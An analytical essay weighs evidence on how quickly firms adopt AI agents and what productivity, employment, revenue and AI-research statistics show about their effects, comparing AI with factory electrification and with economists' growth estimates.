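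For that share to improve, agents have to help with the later steps too. This can happen, as it did at the company studied by He and colleagues, where AI took over much of the reviewing within a year. If quality holds up, a major bottleneck will have become much less important, but otherwise the company will have only postponed dealing with the problems. The Bun rewrite suggests that whether quality holds up depends heavily on how good the tests are, and few companies have tests as thorough as Bun's.

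If the growth comes mainly from better models, other companies can expect similar gains soon after they upgrade, but if developers' experience with the models matters more, they will have to wait most of a year. Among early users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that output rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and they mainly credit the model. At their company, He and colleagues found that output kept rising as developers used AI more, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of new models. When they tested a made-up release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

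Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data end in March 2026 and their app-store data in May, before Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so losses in review and release may already be smaller than they measured. Better coding agents will do less to reduce the last loss, between release and use, because people have limited time to try new apps.

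## How quickly firms adopt agents and reorganise around them

Software companies adopted AI early, and even there much of the gain in coding never reached users. Most firms have not adopted it as fully. The best-known argument that they will take decades to do so comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on how quickly people, companies and laws change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

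### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference list separate obstacles and measures of progress for invention, innovation and each of the two stages of diffusion.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | AI code editor | Trials with real users | Unreliability, and the last details of making a product work |
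| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Software personalised for each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark measures progress only in the top row, so a sudden jump in scores doesn't imply a jump in the other three rows. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic argument would hold no matter how fast methods improved.

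The main argument for expecting slow adoption is that most products, like self-driving cars, have to improve through use. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, could teach itself chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are less dangerous than mistakes in driving, but they still do enough harm to slow learning.

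Much of what an agent would need to know is also unwritten. An experienced clerk may know which suppliers always send their invoices late, but this isn't written in any manual. Agents may therefore have to learn separately in each industry and, for complex work, in each company. Companies that won't share confidential data with AI developers slow this learning further.

Adoption is slowest where errors do the most harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that medical AI often takes three to five years to reach widespread use after it matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings. Hospitals have reason to be cautious. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed the condition.

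Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades because these delays reinforce one another. Developers need users in order to improve a product, but many users wait until the product is better. This loop took several decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor describe decades as the median outcome for AI but give no probabilities.

### What the essay's authors have clarified

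When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some readers took this as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects that support. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted slow effects despite rapid technical progress, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

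That example also shows how quickly some barriers can fall. GPT-5 chose automatically when to think for longer, so millions of users no longer had to learn which model to pick. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the share of users who used thinking models each day rose within days from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

Other obstacles are harder to remove through better design. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software had already made those parts efficient.

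AI could cause harm quickly even if its economic effects are slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can misuse a model without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Their case for calm about such misuse depends instead on society's defences, so someone can accept their economics and reject their views on safety, as the journalist Derek Thompson roughly does.

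### Why factories took decades to use electric motors

Factory electrification is the usual historical model for slow diffusion. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reported that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. By 1929, electric motors supplied more than three quarters of factory power.

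A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. According to History News Network, this arrangement forced factories to stack their floors around the engine and run all the belts at the same speed. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, even if that meant moving materials back and forth.

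*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how factories moved between 1880 and 1930 from shafts and belts to a separate electric motor on each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some energy, but power was only a small part of the cost of most goods. With separate motors, a factory could fit on one floor, arrange its machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The larger gains came from this new layout.

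*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's account, in which owners were slow to rebuild because their old factories still worked. Suppose running a steam factory costs $100 per unit of output, running an electric one costs $80, and building either kind adds $30. An owner with a working steam factory keeps it, because running it costs $100 and switching would cost $110. Once it wears out, a new steam factory would cost $130 and an electric one $110, so the owner switches. If factories last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, one in 40 needs replacing each year, and half are electric after 20 years.

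I made these numbers up, but the result is close to what happened.

 40 years is a plausible life for a factory building, and the real delay from under 5% to half was about two decades.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the spread of factories designed around electricity, which saved both capital and labour. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s. Steam took even longer to raise productivity, with gains coming only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts described in IMF (2025).

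Reorganisation was only one cause of the delay. Electricity also became much cheaper and motors improved, so some owners were waiting for a better product. Electrification is therefore evidence that rebuilding takes time, but not that a finished technology sat unused for 40 years.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In autumn 2025, about 10% said they used it to produce goods or services. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, including work such as marketing and bookkeeping, and 18% said yes in November. Most of that increase came from the new wording. On the new question, the share rose to 22% by July 2026.

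New technologies often spread along an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) places AI early on such a curve, with large firms and knowledge-intensive industries leading adoption. If adoption continued along a standard S-curve at the pace observed over eight months, half of firms would use AI by late 2029. Two data points are too few to establish that this will happen, but the pace is much faster than that of factory electrification.

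The comparison overstates AI adoption, because David measured the share of power that came from motors, while the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI only once a fortnight. The share of work hours spent using AI is closer to David's measure. Narayanan cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The same research team later put the share at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025, or about 2.3 hours of a 40-hour week for the average worker.

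The number of hours people spend using AI has a serious weakness as a measure of agent use, because an agent that works alone overnight adds nothing to it. As agents need less supervision, those hours could fall even as agents do more of the work.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The agents may achieve little, or their benefits may not have arrived yet. Competition could also force firms to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices, so profits wouldn't rise even if output did.

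Evidence on pilot projects is weaker. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's NANDA project, became famous for the claim that 95% of company AI projects fail. It reported that 60% of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot reached production, a much higher share than the 95% claim suggests. By comparison, 40% of organisations had deployed general chatbots. The report relied on a few dozen interviews and a small survey, and it predates the agents of 2026.

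In Boomi's later survey, 86% of organisations had moved beyond pilots. The share of pilots that succeeded could be lower, because a company with one working agent and 19 abandoned ones would count among the 86%.

### The case for much faster adoption

People who expect rapid diffusion point out that agents run on computers companies already own and that employees can instruct them in ordinary language. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five. Anthropic sells AI, but the rapid growth in users isn't seriously in dispute.

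Agents may also help firms adopt them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their deployment. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign factories, agents can write the software that connects them to a company's customer records. They can also replace old programs that no one had time to rewrite, as they did with Bun.

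In the factory example, the owner kept a working steam plant because it cost $100 to run, while a new electric one cost $80 to run and $30 to build. If construction had cost only $15, the new plant would have cost $95 in total, and every owner would have had a reason to switch at once instead of waiting up to 40 years for the old building to wear out. If agents make reorganisation cheap enough, adoption could speed up abruptly for the same reason.

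Competition could add to the pressure on firms to reorganise around agents. A new insurer can design its procedures around agents from the start, and customers may leave older insurers that can't match its prices. The economy would then reorganise partly through new firms replacing old ones.

The strongest numerical evidence for this case is the growth of AI companies. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. None of the figures below comes from audited accounts.

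| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 1.2 billion | Company count |
| OpenAI's run rate, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Statement by its finance chief |
| OpenAI's run rate, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of 2025 | About $9 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

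Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), and Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). If both Anthropic figures are right, its run rate doubled about every two and a half months.

ChatGPT's growth also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed a popular chart of its first 100 million users because it showed only curious early adopters, and noted that the total had reached just 200 million a year later. That total has since grown sixfold, so the slowdown they described was temporary. They are still right that a count of users doesn't show what people do with the product.

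### What revenue can and can't show

Revenue is better evidence of serious use than a survey is, because customers are spending money. Many pay by usage and can stop at any time. The surge in revenue came after both studies of work hours, so those studies probably understate how much people use AI now.

An AI company's revenue can grow quickly without broad adoption. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share of US firms using AI grew by about a fifth, while Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about sevenfold over roughly the same period. Some of that revenue comes from consumers, customers abroad and customers who switched from rivals, but much of the growth probably came from existing users spending far more. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions taken by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, so the surge may mostly reflect deep adoption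 in one line of work.

A run rate can also be larger than the money a company has received. If Anthropic's run rate grew by a constant percentage each month, from $9 billion to $65 billion over seven months, the company took in about $17 billion during that time.

A payment shows what a customer expected to gain, which may differ from what the customer got. An AI company charges for the text its model processes, including failed attempts and work the customer discards. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, to $856 per developer, while output roughly doubled over a somewhat longer period. The tool can still be worth buying. If a developer costs $12,500 a month, a 7% gain in output covers the expense. But anyone who used the supplier's revenue to estimate the growth in the customer's output would have greatly overestimated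 it.

Some spending may not benefit society even when it makes sense for each buyer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite legal services, where competition turns productivity gains into an arms race. If two law firms use agents to write longer filings against each other, both pay the AI company, but the court resolves no more disputes. AI companies' revenue can also understate the benefits, because most people use ChatGPT for free and competition can keep prices well below what the work is worth.

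### Which disagreements are about facts?

Several replies to the essay raise factual disputes that evidence could settle. One is whether agents can do most of their own integration. So far, companies need a lot of human help. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. *AI Deployment and Productivity* (Nomura and Tatsumi, 2026) argues that the work of fitting AI into a business may at first absorb part of the gains. Tatsumi works for Accenture, which sells that kind of work, but the claim can be tested, since falling integration costs would disprove it.

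Another dispute is over how much developers can learn without real-world use. *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another, a problem that appeared only after the cars were in service. If most work involves such surprises, products will improve only as fast as people adopt them. But developers can find many problems before release when a computer can check the results, as it can with much code.

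*Grounded Scaling* (2026) accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly, but predicts a sharp turning point once agents work in environments that can verify their results well enough. After that, it expects improvements to build on one another. It commits to withdrawing this prediction if agents' success rates rise smoothly, which makes the prediction easier to test than most claims in the debate.

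Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, puts most weight on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as a law that requires a doctor's decision. In a footnote, they concede they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds.

### Which disagreements are about the reference class?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* mostly attacks Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of reference class, the group of past cases they use to make predictions about AI. It says they might be "completely right about diffusion", but that this is evidence about institutions, not AI. It argues that earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI imitates thinking itself, so even a slow transformation could be unlike any before it.

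No adoption survey could settle whether AI is spreading as earlier technologies did. If half of all firms used agents by 2030, one side could call it an unusually fast S-curve and the other could call it the start of something new. The two sides also want to predict different things. The reply accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but it focuses more on what AI will eventually do to human life.

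The choice of comparison matters when it changes a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor compare generative AI, which 40% of people had adopted after two years, with personal computers, which 20% had adopted after three. They argue that the comparison should also account for the high price of a PC and the hours people spent on it, which might make AI adoption look slower. The reply instead compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which became widely used in years rather than decades. Those comparisons suit a chatbot, which a person can start using in a minute, better than they suit an agent that handles refunds, because a company has to give the agent access to its records, decide what it may do and change its employees' jobs.

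Economists similarly disagree about what follows adoption. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. A technology like the light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has it. One like the dynamo or the microscope raises growth for longer, because it leads to further changes in production or to new discoveries. Even complete data on how many firms use AI wouldn't show which comparison is right.

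Someone can consistently expect agents to change software companies within a few years and hospitals over decades. Coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while medical systems often aren't adopted until years after they have proved accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027* risks being inconsistent, because the two rest on different ideas of cause and effect. That seems too strong, since the limits they themselves describe on the speed of adoption vary so much between kinds of work.

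## What productivity and employment statistics show

If AI saves firms a lot of work, countries should eventually produce more per hour worked, or produce the same amount with fewer workers. Government agencies track both, but a large saving on a single task can be hard to detect in a national total.

### From task savings to growth

Economists often estimate the national gain from AI with a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how improvements in one part of an economy affect the whole:

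productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Each task counts in proportion to its cost. If a firm spends $100 and AI makes $10 of that work 30% cheaper, the firm saves $3, a productivity gain of about 3%. Productivity here means total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labour and equipment used to produce it.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) contains the best-known estimate, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in April 2024. His commentary *Don’t Believe the AI Hype* gives the inputs. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27%, or total costs by 14.4%, since labour makes up only a little over half of them. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years:

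4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over the decade works out to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He expected GDP to rise somewhat more, by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to TerraDaily. He also thought 0.66% might be too high, because the early experiments covered easy tasks with clear measures of success.

Acemoglu derived the 4.6% figure from a 2023 study that found AI could affect about 20% of US job tasks. According to MIT Sloan, he counted only the tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within the decade, which were less than a quarter of that 20%.

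His estimate of the share of tasks now looks too low. By August 2025, American workers were using AI for 5.7% of their hours. If AI cuts the time a task takes by 30%, the same work would have taken about 8% of their hours without it. A 30% saving is still reasonable. Output at the software company that He and colleagues studied rose 1.46-fold, which means that each pull request took about 32% less time.

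The table recalculates the gain with newer inputs. The 90% saving comes from the earlier example of an agent that is right 99% of the time and whose work nobody checks. No row subtracts the cost of running the agents.

| Assumptions | Share of tasks | Labour saving | Total cost saving | Gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 27% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
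| Slightly wider use than in 2025 | 10% | 30% | 16% | 1.6% | 0.2 |
| Use on every task in the 2023 estimate | 20% | 30% | 16% | 3.2% | 0.3 |
| The same tasks, with no checking | 20% | 90% | 48% | 9.6% | 1.0 |

With inputs that are defensible in late 2026, the formula gives a gain roughly two to five times Acemoglu's figure, which is still modest. The gain is large only in the last row. If agents became dependable enough for people to stop checking them, the benefit would triple even if AI didn't spread to any new tasks.

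### Why other economists expect more

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put their own reading of the research into Acemoglu's formula and got a central estimate of 0.68 percentage points of added productivity growth a year, about ten times his. AI could produce that gain by, for example, cutting total costs by 34% on 20% of tasks. The two estimates differ because of their inputs, so better data on tasks and savings could narrow the gap.

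Their other estimate, 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, is based on the growth that followed past technological revolutions. It includes benefits the formula leaves out, such as new products and reorganised firms. But it assumes that AI will raise growth as those technologies did, which is part of what sceptics dispute.

Other estimates fall in between or higher. OECD economists expect 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to the abstract reproduced in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). Anthropic's estimate, based on how people use Claude, is 0.7 to 1.8 points. *AI Economics* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Acemoglu used the same theory and accounting framework, yet their estimates differ by a factor of about 16. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high figure, and conversation records don't show how long users spend checking the results.

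The formula also gives a total but no timetable. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds a timetable based on how quickly comparable technologies spread. It warns that data on AI's early effects are limited.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can look worse while firms prepare to become more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train staff, redesign jobs and move its records into new systems. The hours spent on this count as labour, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises when the firm starts to benefit.

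In this invented example, a firm has 100 hours of labour a year and spends some of them on redesign for two years.

| Year | Hours making goods | Hours on redesign | Goods per hour of making them | Total goods | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 115 | 1.15 |

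Official figures first understate the technology's effect and then overstate it. The firm's measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1, even though the firm is no worse at making goods. In year 3 measured productivity rises by 22%, but the firm has become only about 10% better at making them.

Disappointing figures in years 1 and 2 can't support the J-curve on their own, because a technology that does very little would also produce them. If there is a J-curve, firms that reorganised around AI in 2024 should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that started in 2026. If AI does little, the early adopters will have spent money and gained little, and many should cut back. Existing customers are instead spending more, which counts somewhat against the view that AI does little, but they may be doing so because they fear falling behind.

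The hidden investment also has to be large enough to offset the productivity gain. To hide a one-point gain, firms would have to divert an extra 1% of all working hours to preparation, or about 24 minutes of every worker's 40-hour week. That is plausible for one year, given that the average worker spent about 2.3 hours a week using AI in 2025. But hiding another one-point gain the next year would take another 24 minutes a week. After five such years, preparation would take about two hours of each worker's week, and anyone who attributed flat productivity to a J-curve would need evidence of those hours.

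Some economists try to directly measure investment that the usual accounts leave out. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London adds spending on data and other intangible assets. His central estimate, in a talk announced by MS2Discovery, is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

### What the latest US figures show

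US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output rose at a 3.7% rate while hours barely changed. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

The yearly figure is more useful because quarterly growth varies a lot. A year earlier, the annualised quarterly rate was 4.9%, but growth over the previous 12 months was only 1.9%. Revisions are also large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. That 0.7-point increase is larger than the annual boost in every row but the last in the table of AI's possible gains.

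Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, so it is hard to credit AI with the difference. Growth of about 2% is also close to the average since 1947, so the slower period before 2019 looks unusual. Growth has since slowed as AI use has spread, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

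The dispute over AI's share of productivity growth is partly about what counts as an effect of AI. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026), a Reuters report, said an AI spending boom had probably fuelled the strong growth in late 2025. But building data centres can raise output even if agents make no one more productive. Economists in the report also pointed to trade and immigration policies that had reduced labour demand and supply. The US economy added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, while output kept growing.

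None of this rules out a substantial contribution from AI. If AI had cut the time for the tasks people used it on by 30%, it would have saved about 2.4% of working time by August 2025, or nearly 0.9 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. But this would appear in productivity statistics only if people used the saved time to produce more. If an employee finishes a report two hours early and relaxes for the rest of the day, the employee benefits but measured productivity doesn't rise.

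Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist, said in Upwork (2026) that he and his colleagues had surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and that most firms reported little measurable impact from AI so far. McKinsey similarly found that the share of companies where AI had any effect on profit hadn't changed in a year. Executives rarely know what their firm would have produced without AI, so their answers, like the estimates made by developers in METR's study, are only rough evidence.

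### Jobs for young workers

The strongest sign of an effect on employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP, a large payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could speed up.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group therefore ended up 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

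1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them at a higher rate. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case that it did. Jobs exposed to AI usually require a degree, and when the researchers adjusted for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at college, this adjustment would also remove part of AI's real effect.

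The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's national survey. From 2022 to 2024, it was 2 points in that survey, which could be due to chance, and 13 points in ADP's data. The two sources' figures are close for professional, information and financial services, but differ most for education, health and public administration, where the bureau had changed how it weights its survey. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

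Google economists blamed higher interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation looks weak because adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed the result.

### Was it remote work?

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Junior employees need supervision and learn from the people around them, so a firm whose senior staff work from home has less reason to hire junior ones. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the two traits.

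One study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Analysed separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires between low- and high-exposure jobs. In an analysis that included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

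The timing supports explanations other than AI for the fall in junior hiring. Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University (2026), also found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

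Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with ADP's data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements. Peter Cappelli thinks remote work holds junior staff back, but he told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's measures of remote work were "very indirect" and their measures of AI even weaker.

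Remote work probably explains part of the decline, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the ADP gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after the pandemic. Neither study can separate the effects of remote work and AI by comparing occupations, because few jobs are highly exposed to only one of them.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't avoids some of this problem. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers' AI use to official labour records and, according to Lambert and Schindler, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence about early chatbots, but the two years ended before most coding agents became products.

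Unemployment figures haven't shown a large effect either. According to Digital Applied (2026), an Anthropic study from March found a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers who were exposed to AI and those who weren't. It also found that 22-to-25-year-olds were 14% less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, though that result was only marginally significant. Both findings can be true because young people who can't get such a job may take a different one or stay in education, so they don't count as unemployed.

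### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react sooner than payrolls, because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* describes a study in *Management Science* that found that advertisements for the most exposed writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% compared with less exposed ones within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

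Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Demand in job categories exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their posted hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to care less about expertise when they think AI can supply some of it.

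In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a more encouraging account. They found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, that clients were combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work for freelancers. They are also business partners, since Upwork (2026) offers an app inside ChatGPT and training it developed with OpenAI.

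Their finding about budgets and the UCLA study could both be correct. A project to build an AI system may be bigger than one to write a product description, and its larger budget doesn't help the person who used to write product descriptions. Upwork's own July figures show mixed effects. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from that work rose by about 65%.

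Freelance sites also provide rare market evidence of unreliable AI output. Freelancer.com's listings for correcting AI-generated work rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. One editor spent two to three hours fixing each card in a tarot deck of roughly 100 AI-made images, or at least 200 hours in all. These listings show that some clients pay heavily to have AI's mistakes fixed. But the increase could simply reflect wider use of AI, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from the listings without knowing how much AI-made work clients accepted unchanged.

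### Why national totals can't identify the cause

Statistics reflect the use of agents only after a long delay. The Danish records end in late 2024, and Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025. The gap in young people's employment began in 2023, when hardly any firms used agents, so agents can't have started it. Productivity figures are more recent, but a gain of 0.3 points a year could take many years to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

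Even perfectly up-to-date totals wouldn't show why the gains were small. Suppose AI has reduced a country's costs by 2%. It might have cut costs by 40% on 5% of tasks, or by 10% on 20% of tasks:

5% × 40% = 20% × 10% = 2%

National accounts would record the same 2% saving whether AI saved 40% of the time spent on 5% of tasks or 10% of the time spent on 20% of tasks. In the first case, the tools work well but few firms use them, as one would expect if adoption were the main obstacle. In the second, firms use them widely but lose most of the benefit, perhaps because people have to check and repair the AI's work. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need firms' records of which tasks they give to agents and how much time those tasks still take, including checking.

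## Whether agents speed up research and development

AI laboratories can see which tasks they give to agents and how long those tasks take, and in 2026 they began to publish some of these figures. They can also use agents in their own research without waiting for customers or regulators. If that research speeds up, better agents will arrive sooner and may speed it up further. Sceptics doubt that this loop is strong, because research depends on much more than writing code.

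### How much faster can research go without more experiments?

A researcher looking for a better way to train models has to choose an idea from many candidates, write the code, train a model and interpret the result. An agent might cut the coding from a week to an hour, but the training run still takes as long and uses as many chips as before. In biology, the researcher may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

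Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Amdahl's law will limit the overall gain if many bottlenecks remain, and that some bottlenecks become visible only when progress reaches them. For example, the need for new energy infrastructure wasn't obvious until companies started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

AI research is often limited by computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Running agents takes computing power that could otherwise go to this work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though the starting share is unknown.

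How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can replace experiments. Some results are impossible to guess, so more thinking doesn't help. But researchers with more time can also discard weak ideas before testing them, design smaller tests and stop failing runs early. A simple model combines the two inputs:

research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *L* is labour and *E* is the number of experiments, both starting at 1. The number ρ controls how easily one replaces the other, and economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows research output if agents multiply labour while the number of experiments stays the same.

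| How well labour replaces experiments | 10× labour | 100× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the model gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a process in which labour takes half the time, so a laboratory that automated all of its researchers' work could at most double its output. When σ is 1, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research ten times faster.

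Nobody knows which row describes AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, economists who tried to estimate the figure from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing got inconclusive results. The number of experiments isn't fixed, since the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But that growth already supports the current pace of progress, so the stock would have to grow faster to increase that pace.

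### What AI laboratories report about themselves

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures the speed of research. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, while output per developer roughly doubled. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the constraint at Anthropic too.

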